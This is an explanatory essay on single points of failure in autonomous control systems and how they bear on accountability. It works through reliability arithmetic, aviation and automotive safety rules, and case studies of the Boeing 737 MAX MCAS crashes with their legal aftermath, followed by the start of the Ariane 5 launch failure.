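# Single points of failure in autonomous control systems and why they matter for accountability

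## What a single point of failure is, and what it means to answer for one

A single point of failure is a part of a system whose failure alone is enough to make the system unsafe or stop it working. The term comes from engineering, where designers of aircraft, cars and railway signals try to get rid of such parts. Autonomous control systems are machines and programs that sense their surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without a person giving each command. Single points of failure matter a good deal in these systems because often nobody is close enough to step in when a part breaks. And when such a system hurts someone, a person or a company has to answer for it, whether or not they could have prevented the harm.

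*Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (Koopman, 2014) compares a single-engine aeroplane with a twin-engine airliner. The small aeroplane loses all its thrust when its engine quits, but the airliner can fly on and land with its remaining engine, so neither of its engines is a single point of failure. This is redundancy, which means having more than one part that can do the same job. But if both engines draw their fuel through one pump, that pump is a single point of failure, and counting engines would not reveal it. If the pump stops and starves both engines, the result is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate parts at once.

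A single point of failure can be hardware, software, a communication link, a person or an organisation. A driverless truck that carries pallets across a warehouse floor where people work could have several. Its only laser scanner is one, because the truck can't detect its surroundings without it. The program that turns scanner readings into steering is another if nothing else checks the result. So is the radio link that carries the truck's instructions, if the truck has no safe response when the link drops. If the shift supervisor carries the only stop button, she is a single point of failure too, because nobody else can press it while she is at lunch. The manufacturer is one if nobody else can correct the software, since a dangerous fault would remain in every truck of that model until the manufacturer fixed it.

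### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series when the system needs all of them, and in parallel when it needs only one. If part $i$ works with probability $R_i$ and the parts fail independently, a system of two parts works with probability $R_1R_2$ in series and $1-(1-R_1)(1-R_2)$ in parallel. Suppose every part of the warehouse truck fails on one trip in a hundred.

| Arrangement | Chance of failure on a trip |
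|---|---|
| One scanner | 1% |
| One scanner and one computer, in series | 1.99% |
| Two scanners in parallel | 0.01% |
| Two scanners in parallel, then one computer | 1.0099% |
| Three scanners in parallel, then one computer | 1.0001% |

Adding a second scanner makes the sensing a hundred times more reliable, but the truck still fails on just over one trip in a hundred because the computer fails about that often. A third scanner would barely change that. A single point of failure is a part in series with everything else, so the system can never be more reliable than that part.

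The arithmetic holds only if the two parts fail independently. Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong answer if dust can cloud both scanner lenses, or if two identical computers share a programming mistake. Someone also has to notice when the first part fails. Koopman's airliner has to divert to a nearby airport as soon as one engine stops, before the other can fail too. If the first failure stays hidden, the aircraft keeps flying with one working part while the crew believe they have two.

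### The aviation rule and the automotive metric

In the United States, the rule for airliners is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, issued the current text in its 2024 regulation *System Safety Assessments*. Under the rule, a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure".

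These are separate tests, and a design has to pass both. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the non-binding guidance that accompanies the rule, puts "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have such an event about once in 330 years. Under the ban on single failures, designers must assume that any one component fails on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and make sure the result is not a catastrophe. So a valve that fails once in ten billion hours meets the numerical target but still breaks the rule if its failure alone would bring the aircraft down.

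One good reason for the single-failure rule, even when the estimated probability of failure is very small, is that it still protects passengers if the estimate is wrong. The FAA concedes that data on component failure rates are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. The idea goes back to a "single fault" criterion from the early years of aviation, but the explicit wording in this paragraph of the regulation is recent. The 2019 version, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only extreme improbability in that paragraph.

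The rule has gaps, most of them deliberate. It excludes certain brake failures, jammed flight controls, bursting engine rotors and flying propeller debris, which other sections of the code cover. The guidance also lets a manufacturer disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree that it would not happen, but the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue this.

The FAA's definition of a single failure is important for autonomous systems because it includes any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". Two channels therefore count as one until the manufacturer shows that they are independent. The guidance lists problems that tend to undermine independence, including a lost power supply, leaking fluid, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in the requirements or the design.

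It also covers the failure that nobody notices, which it calls latent. Take a catastrophe that needs two failures, one of which can lie hidden. If the hidden failure is present with a probability of one in a thousand, the remaining part may fail no more often than about once in a million flight hours, because

$$10^{-3}\times10^{-6}=10^{-9}.$$

If the remaining part fails ten times as often, the hidden failure must be ten times less likely to keep the overall risk the same. Frequent self-tests can achieve this by shortening the time a failed backup goes undetected.

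Carmakers use a measure that works more like a budget. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts functions into risk classes from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D, the highest (the letters stand for Automotive Safety Integrity Level). For the upper three classes it has a single-point fault metric. As *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* explains, the metric covers single-point faults, which are dangerous and have no diagnostic to catch them, and residual faults, which slip past a diagnostic that exists. With $\lambda$ for a failure rate,

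$$\text{metric}=1-\frac{\lambda_{\text{single-point}}+\lambda_{\text{residual}}}{\lambda_{\text{total}}}.$$

The total also includes safe faults, which do no harm, and multiple-point faults, which do harm only in combination. The engineering blog Systems Synapse gives the targets as at least 90 per cent for ASIL B, 97 per cent for ASIL C and 99 per cent for ASIL D.

Suppose the safety-related electronics of a braking system have a total rate of 1,000 faults per billion hours. One group of components produces dangerous faults at a rate of 100, and a diagnostic catches 95 per cent of them, which leaves 5. Another component has no diagnostic and adds 3. Undetected dangerous faults therefore occur at a rate of 8 per billion hours, and the metric is 1 − 8/1,000, or 99.2 per cent, which meets the target for the highest risk class.

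It still contains faults that can each defeat the braking function on their own. The aviation rule would prohibit such faults if they could cause a catastrophe. Koopman argues that where a failure is likely to kill someone, designers have to remove every single point of failure, however unlikely. He does not accept a "failsafe" on the same chip as a remedy, because he thinks any fault on a chip can corrupt anything else on it, including the failsafe. His standard is stricter than a percentage and probably more expensive to meet.

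Another weakness of the metric is that it is a ratio, so adding harmless faults improves the score. If the same system gains circuitry that adds 1,000 harmless faults per billion hours, its score rises to 99.6 per cent, even though it still has the same 8 dangerous faults. A companion figure in the standard partly compensates for this. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in *In Compliance*, describes this figure as an estimate of how often random hardware failures will produce a hazard. Because it is a rate, adding harmless circuitry does not improve it.

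Both figures, however, cover only random hardware failures. A programming mistake is in every copy of the software from the first day and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur. ISO 26262 deals with such mistakes through requirements on how engineers develop and check a system, and the 99.2 per cent figure does not include them. That figure also excludes the risks of a supervisor looking away or of only one company being able to repair a whole fleet. The warehouse truck could therefore pass with an excellent score even if its stop button were in an empty canteen.

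### Stopping, carrying on and taking over

A design can respond to a failure by going to a safe state, which usually means stopping, or by continuing to work. Engineers call the stopping kind fail-safe and the continuing kind fail-operational. A railway signal that turns red when its electronics fail is fail-safe, because a halted train is normally out of danger. An airliner at cruising height has no halted state to go to, so its flight controls must be fail-operational. (The FAA uses "fail-safe" more loosely, for a whole approach to design that includes backups to "enable continued function" after a failure.)

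Road vehicles fall between trains, which can stop safely when something fails, and airliners, which must keep flying. An automated car that cannot continue is meant to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Whether that state is safe depends on where the car stops, and getting there takes working brakes, steering and some sensing, so even a car designed to be fail-safe must be fail-operational for the few seconds it takes to stop. Some operators add remote assistance, in which people at a distance advise the car without steering it. This can help when the car cannot interpret a situation, but it adds a data link and a staffed office, either of which can fail. If the car cannot proceed without a response, the failure of either one will keep it from proceeding.

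People can intervene in an automated system by overriding it or by shutting it down. The override path is the chain of parts and people through which someone can replace the automation's command with another. The shutdown path is the chain through which someone can stop the system. A driver who turns the wheel against the lane-keeping system uses an override path. The warehouse supervisor's button gives her only a shutdown path, so she can halt the truck but cannot steer it round a fallen worker. In an airliner in flight, a shutdown path for the whole aircraft would be useless, so people must rely on the override path.

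Neither path is much use if it runs through the part that has failed. Suppose the truck's stop button sends a message to the main computer, which then cuts the motor. If the computer freezes, the truck can no longer drive itself or be stopped with the button, which still looks as if it works. Koopman states the equivalent rule for software, that one task must not handle both normal operation and the backup, because the fault that stops normal operation will probably stop the backup too. For the same reason, a task should not be the only check on its own work. Some designs go further and have several separate channels vote on a command.

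People are parts of these paths too. Where a safety analysis relies on an aircraft's crew to correct a failure, the FAA's guidance is that the manufacturer should verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. If the manufacturer establishes this, and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew makes the correction, which in effect treats the pilot as a part that never fails. The FAA does not consider it feasible at present to assign probabilities to crew errors.

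The guidance warns manufacturers against using crew action in place of proper design, and there may be no better method, since a made-up error rate for pilots would hardly be an improvement. But a safety case can still rest on somebody's quick reaction without anyone having estimated how often people react that quickly. After an accident, the late reaction is easy to see, while the assumption that the person would react in time is in a document few people have read.

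### What it means to answer for a failure

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a compliment. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue in *Two Concepts of Accountability* and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call another to account. His definition of the mechanism in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is strict enough to test cases against. It requires an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an inspectorate or a professional tribunal. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why, and the forum can question the actor and judge the answers. There must also be some prospect of consequences for the actor. The forum need not punish anyone, but for Bovens that prospect separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

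Bovens wrote with European public bodies in mind, but his definition applies easily to a carmaker in front of a safety regulator. It also excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that posts its crash statistics on a website is being transparent, but it is not accountable until a particular body can question it about them. Accountability also differs from control, because control is power over something, while accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what someone has already done. It is possible to have either without the other.

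Accountability also differs from causal responsibility, blame and liability. Suppose the warehouse truck's scanner fogs up and the truck breaks a worker's leg. Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the injury, which plainly includes the fogged scanner, although a scanner cannot answer questions about what happened. Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and it may fall on the supervisor within the hour, before anyone knows about the scanner. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and the law may place it on the warehouse owner even if the owner did nothing wrong. Accountability would require someone, perhaps the manufacturer, to explain to an inspector why the truck had only one scanner. An insurer's payment can settle the liability without anyone giving that explanation.

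In large organisations it is often hard to say who should explain a decision, because so many people contribute to it that no outsider can tell who did what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes several ways for a forum to cope. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or start with the person at the top and let the questions pass down the hierarchy. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which he thinks is rarely fair. Or it can judge each individual by what he or she contributed, which he considers the most morally adequate approach. This is also the most laborious, since the forum has to untangle the contributions first.

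This difficulty remains even when a single point of failure, such as one sensor or one person, seems to explain the outcome. Somebody decided to fit only one sensor, somebody else approved the decision, and a third person may have removed the backup to save money. A forum that examines only the broken part will miss the people who made these earlier decisions.

Two claims connect the engineering with accountability, and we can test both against accidents. The first is that concentrated control makes a system fragile. The series arithmetic supports this, but redundancy has drawbacks too. A twin-engine aeroplane is nearly twice as likely as a single-engine one to have at least one engine fail on a given flight, and every added monitor can raise false alarms. A single simple part may occasionally be safer than a complicated pair. The claim holds where one part's failure decided the outcome and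 a feasible, independent second part would have changed it.

The other claim is that concentrated control also concentrates accountability, so that one person or organisation answers for an outcome because one mechanism determined it. This can help a regulator, who knows whom to summon when one company designs, runs and repairs a fleet. But the person who answers may be whoever was closest to the mechanism, like the supervisor with the button, and may have had no power to change it.

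Concentration can also leave the only evidence with the party being questioned. Accountability begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", as Johan Olsen puts it in a line quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*. The facts about an automated system are mostly in its logs. If the manufacturer holds the only copy, an inspector has to take its word for what the truck's scanner detected.

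## Boeing's MCAS: one sensor that could move the tail

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good first test of whether concentrated control makes a system fragile, and whether it also determines who is accountable for the harm. Airlines began flying the MAX in 2017. One flown by the Indonesian carrier Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight control program, to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to hold it up.

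### How MCAS worked

Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The 737 measures this angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, which swing to line up with the airflow. The horizontal stabiliser is a small wing at the tail that pilots tilt to keep the aircraft in balance, an adjustment called trimming. For quicker changes, they pull or push the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. The stabiliser is larger than the elevators, so when it is far out of position, the pilots may have to pull very hard on the column just to fly level.

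Boeing added MCAS because of the MAX's engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, explained the reason in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019. The new engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and also had software trim the nose down in those conditions. It worked like this:

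1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps, the panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing, fully retracted.
2. It started when the reading from one vane passed a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. It then tilted the stabiliser nose-down for up to nine or ten seconds.
4. If the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
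5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS started again.

This sequence ends by itself when the vane works, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. If the vane is stuck at a high reading, nothing MCAS does to the aircraft can bring the reading down, so the pilots' own correction leads to another activation five seconds later.

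A high reading from one vane was enough to start MCAS, whatever the other vane measured. So although the aircraft carried two sensors for the same quantity, MCAS had no sensor redundancy.

Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for moderately high speeds, then extended it to low speeds, where a control surface has to move further to have the same effect. The usual published figures for stabiliser movement per activation are 0.6 degrees in the early design and 2.5 degrees in the final one. Flight data in the Ethiopian accident investigation bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), fit the second figure. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a nine-second activation would move it about 2.4 degrees.

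The 737's trim scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, fully nose-up, and each unit is roughly a degree. The Ethiopian aircraft's stabiliser was at 4.6 units when MCAS first acted. If nobody reversed them, two activations of 2.5 degrees would take it to the nose-down limit, compared with eight activations of 0.6 degrees.

### A hazard rating that relied on the pilots

Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how bad its effects would be, and the rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS to its full limit as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A major failure might reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload. A catastrophic rating would have triggered the one-in-a-billion requirement of section 25.1309, which a single vane could hardly have met.

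The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the column and follow memorised procedures. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and the company kept the same rating.

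In its simulator tests, Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have, so the test pilots saw the nose drop, felt the column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel beside them turning. Boeing said it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement regardless of its cause. That would be reasonable only if the cause had no other effects, and a false angle-of-attack reading also corrupts the airspeed and altitude displays and sets off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing simulated none of these effects, so it tested the pilots on a much simpler emergency than the one the sensor could produce.

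### Three flights with the same fault

The fault first appeared on the Lion Air aircraft one flight before the crash. The aircraft had recently received a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, according to *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. On that earlier flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran throughout. MCAS pushed the nose down several times before the crew realised that the aircraft was trimming by itself.

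The captain then moved two switches marked STAB TRIM CUTOUT, which disconnect the electric motor from the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again, and the crew flew to their destination trimming by hand. They told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and one other warning light. KNKT found that the defect entry was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault.

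On the next flight, Lion Air 610, a different crew faced the same 20-degree disagreement between the sensors from take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed, because the instruments on the two sides differed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. They trimmed back up, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps again, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered almost all of these movements but did not fully counter the last few. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

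Nine days later, the FAA described the repeated nose-down movements in an emergency directive and told pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there for the rest of the flight. According to EAIB, Ethiopian Airlines had added the new instructions to its flight manual by the following day. So the crew of Ethiopian 302, unlike the Lion Air crews, had an official description of the problem. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 in total.

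Just after lift-off from Addis Ababa, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane's never went above 15.3, and the captain's stick shaker started. The autopilot failed to engage on his first two attempts, then engaged and stayed on for 32 seconds. During that time it used a false minimum speed, calculated from the bad reading, and lowered the nose to accelerate towards it. MCAS could act once the autopilot had disconnected and the flaps were up.

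| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left vane begins to read wrongly | about 5.6 units |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS activation lasts nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | Second activation; the captain trims against it for nine seconds | 2.3 afterwards |
| 05:40:38 | The crew most likely set the cutout switches | 2.3 |
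| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, with no effect | 2.3 |
| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working | about the same |
| 05:43:11 | With electric trim restored, the crew make two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth activation lasts about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end | |

The crew reached the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted. But the stabiliser was still well below its position before the first activation, and the pilots had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes. After the fourth activation the aircraft pitched more than 40 degrees nose-down, reached 500 knots and crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

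The NTSB concluded that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. Three crews are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail to respond as Boeing expected, but their responses show that a safety analysis should not have treated an immediate, correct response as certain.

### Why the pilots could not override it

The pilots had several ways to counter MCAS, each with a serious limitation. They could hold the nose up with the column, but only for as long as they had the strength. The trim switches on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. The FAA's directive prescribed the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS for good.

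However, the cutout switches that shut down MCAS also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which was their best means of moving the stabiliser back to its correct position. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic trim, but on the MAX either switch disconnected both the automatic trim and the pilots' electric trim.

With the motor cut off, the pilots could move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel beside each pilot's knee, linked to it by cables. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on the stabiliser, and pulling back on the column can add to the load because the elevators push against the movement the pilots want. A pilot can relieve some of the load by easing off the column for a moment while turning the wheel, but then the nose drops. The Ethiopian crew were about 1,500 feet above the airfield when they cut off the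 motor. When the first officer tried to turn the wheel, the aircraft was flying at around 340 knots, the fastest Boeing permitted airlines to fly it.

The false reading had also contributed to that speed. EAIB found that the flight management computer had detected a large difference between the left and right airspeeds and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. The pilots received no explicit alert about this, and the engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The crew could have pulled the throttles back themselves. As the aircraft accelerated, the manual wheel became harder to turn.

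A faulty reading from the single vane activated MCAS, set off misleading cockpit warnings and helped put the aircraft in a condition where the fallback was nearly useless. This was a common-cause failure, because one fault compromised both the automation and the crew's ability to correct it. Boeing's analysis counted the pilots as an independent safeguard, but they relied on instruments that used the same vane.

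The autothrottle episode also shows that a cross-check was feasible. A computer was already comparing airspeeds from the two sides and rejecting the result when they differed too much. The right-hand vane worked throughout the flight, so if MCAS had compared the two vanes in the same way, it would not have activated.

One fair objection is that the Ethiopian crew could still have recovered by holding the electric trim switch until the column felt light and only then using the cutout switches. The flight recorder shows that nine seconds of trimming by the captain raised the stabiliser by about 1.9 units. At that rate, returning it to 4.6 would have taken roughly another 11 seconds, and he would then have had five seconds to reach the switches. This was possible for a pilot who understood the sequence and could follow it while the stick shaker rattled and a ground-proximity warning sounded.

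### The dispute over the pilots' part

*Safety board*, Koenig and Krisher's 2019 article for the Associated Press, reported Boeing's early position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem swiftly and follow a longstanding procedure. The pilots might well have become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, operators who take the blame for a system they barely controlled. But the final report by KNKT, the official investigators, listed nine contributing factors and treated Boeing as the catalyst, according to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

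EAIB went further and attributed the crash almost entirely to the aircraft. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes its finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance, and in December 2022 it published its own comments because EAIB had left them out of the final report. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had contributed even more to the sequence of events than the design mistakes had.

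The two positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Crew performance can explain why Ethiopian 302 crashed when the earlier Lion Air flight had landed, but not why one bad vane was enough to put each of three crews in the same emergency within five months. The best argument for studying the pilots comes from John Lauber, a former NTSB member, who said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that investigators who ignore the other contributing factors miss safety lessons, including why the crew failed to take effective action. His argument supports finding out what pilots can do in such an emergency, which Boeing's tests had not established.

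In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to address this problem. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts the crew might face. It also asked the FAA to require the same of other airliner manufacturers and to notify foreign regulators. The remaining recommendations called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, rules requiring manufacturers to use those methods, and cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first.

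That last request had a precedent outside Boeing. The NTSB compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed probes became blocked and its crew could not diagnose the problem from a succession of failure messages. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry had already acknowledged that the available methods for testing assumptions about pilots were poor. The NTSB thought better methods probably existed by 2019, but the FAA's 2024 guidance still assigns no probability to crew error.

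### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. Boeing described three changes to MCAS in its statement on the Indonesian final report. MCAS now activates only if both vanes agree, and only once in response to a false reading. It can never move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to overcome with the column.

Any one of these changes would have made the crashes much less likely. The first removes the single point of failure, and the other two limit the damage if the comparison fails. The limit on movement is especially useful because pilots can then keep control without working out what is wrong.

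If the two vanes disagree, the computer can't determine which one is right, so MCAS stays off. That makes MCAS fail-safe rather than fail-operational, which is acceptable only if pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. Comparing the vanes also won't catch a fault that affects both equally, such as icing. A faulty vane can still trigger the stick shaker on one side and cause false readings on one pilot's instruments.

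A third, independent source would let the computers outvote a bad vane. Europe's aviation regulator asked for one, and Boeing agreed to develop a value calculated from other flight data instead of adding another vane. A US law of December 2022 ties this system to the approval of the largest MAX, the MAX 10, and gives airlines three years from that approval to install it on MAXs already in service. The FAA had not approved the MAX 10 by the end of 2025, so US law allows airlines to fly existing MAXs without a third source until at least 2029.

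### Who answered for it

The bodies that examined the design most closely had no power to punish anyone for it. Under the international rules for accident investigation, EAIB's purpose was to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB could only make recommendations to the FAA. Boeing's directors removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. Criminal courts could have imposed heavier consequences, but the case before them concerned a narrower issue than the choice of one sensor.

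In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement reached at the same time, the department would not pursue the charge if Boeing paid a settlement and kept certain promises for three years. The agreement attributed the deception to two of Boeing's technical pilots, and prosecutors concluded that senior management had not facilitated it.

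One of the two was Mark Forkner, who had been the MAX's chief technical pilot and dealt with the FAA staff who decided what training pilots would need. A federal grand jury indicted him in October 2021. Prosecutors alleged he learned in 2016 that MCAS would operate at low speeds and concealed this from the FAA, which then left MCAS out of its training requirements. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud.

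Forkner's defenders saw him as a scapegoat. He had not designed MCAS, connected it to a single vane or rated its hazard, and his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him how far the system had changed. His defenders believed the government had prosecuted one employee for an organisation's decision, and had chosen the one who happened to deal with the regulator. Prosecutors replied that they had charged him with deceiving the FAA, not with the design, and that one person could do this regardless of who designed MCAS.

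The reply is right that an engineer's bad decision does not justify a colleague misleading a regulator, and that a regulator cannot ask for training to deal with a hazard it doesn't know about. But the defenders have the stronger argument about accountability. Even a conviction would have explained only what Forkner told the FAA, not why Boeing let one vane control the stabiliser. Forkner, the only individual to stand trial, had some power over what pilots learned about MCAS but, as far as the charges showed, none over its sensor.

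It is also uncertain how much the alleged deception mattered. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that if Boeing had been honest with the FAA, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes. This is plausible for Lion Air 610, whose crew did not know that MCAS existed, but less certain for Ethiopian 302, because the FAA had by then told airlines about the problem. Simulator practice might have worked where a new manual page did not, but the crew would still have had to use the same switches and turn the same heavy wheel.

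The case against the company lasted much longer. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had said Boeing's crime may have been the deadliest corporate crime in US history, rejected the plea deal and sent the two sides back to negotiate.

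In May 2025 the department presented a new deal that required no guilty plea. Boeing would pay a fine of $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and put $444.5 million into a fund for the victims' families, about $1.28 million for each person killed. Prosecutors defended the deal by arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. That risk was real, since they had already lost the Forkner trial.

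O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no power to refuse. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", as Newsmax reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Thirty-one families asked the federal appeals court in New Orleans to revive the case, and on 31 March 2026 three judges unanimously refused. A Boeing lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it, as WTOP News reported in *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026).

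Boeing has paid families in the civil courts without a full examination of what it did. It settled most of their claims confidentially. It had accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash before those cases reached juries, so the juries decided only how much it owed. A jury awarded $28.45 million to the widower of Shikha Garg in November 2025. Another awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo in May 2026, and a third awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan in August, as CP24 reported in *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Admitting liability spares families from proving fault, but it also means that nobody at Boeing has to explain to the jury why MCAS relied on one vane.

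The Polish carrier LOT, the one airline that took Boeing to trial, had to prove more. It sued for $250 million over the grounding and alleged that Boeing had misrepresented the MAX. *US jury finds Boeing not guilty in 737 MAX grounding lawsuit* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a Seattle jury found Boeing not liable.

The Stumo family had also sought to make Boeing executives and the company's suppliers pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The court dismissed those claims before trial. According to KNBA's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026), the family's lawyers intend to pursue them on appeal.

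## Ariane 5: two identical computers with the same fault

MCAS used only one of the 737 MAX's two vanes, whereas the European rocket Ariane 5 had two guidance units and a main computer that could switch between them. A single fault still destroyed the rocket on its first flight, which launched from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 with nobody on board. About 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, both units stopped working within a twentieth of a second of each other, and the rocket swerved and broke up. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to software that had no purpose after liftoff.

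### From a useless calculation to break-up

Ariane 5 steered by swivelling its engine nozzles. An inertial reference system, which contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer, calculated the rocket's orientation and speed. It sent these to the main computer, which moved the nozzles. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran at the same time, ready to take over.

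Before launch, while the rocket stands still, each unit aligns itself by finding which way is down and which way is north. On Ariane 4, the alignment routine kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let the launch crew restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept the routine so that the two rockets would have the same software. It therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight, when its output was meaningless.

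The software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. When the value exceeded that limit, the conversion caused an error that the program had no protection against. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit had the same error about 0.05 seconds later and shut down too, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The routine that calculated the value would have ended by itself about ten seconds later.

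The active unit then sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern instead of measurements. The main computer used the pattern as flight data and calculated that the rocket had veered off course. It swung the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's nozzle, as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and the aerodynamic loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage. The separation triggered the rocket's self-destruct system, which worked as designed.

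### Why a healthy unit switched itself off

Engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4. The Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three values against a trajectory, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

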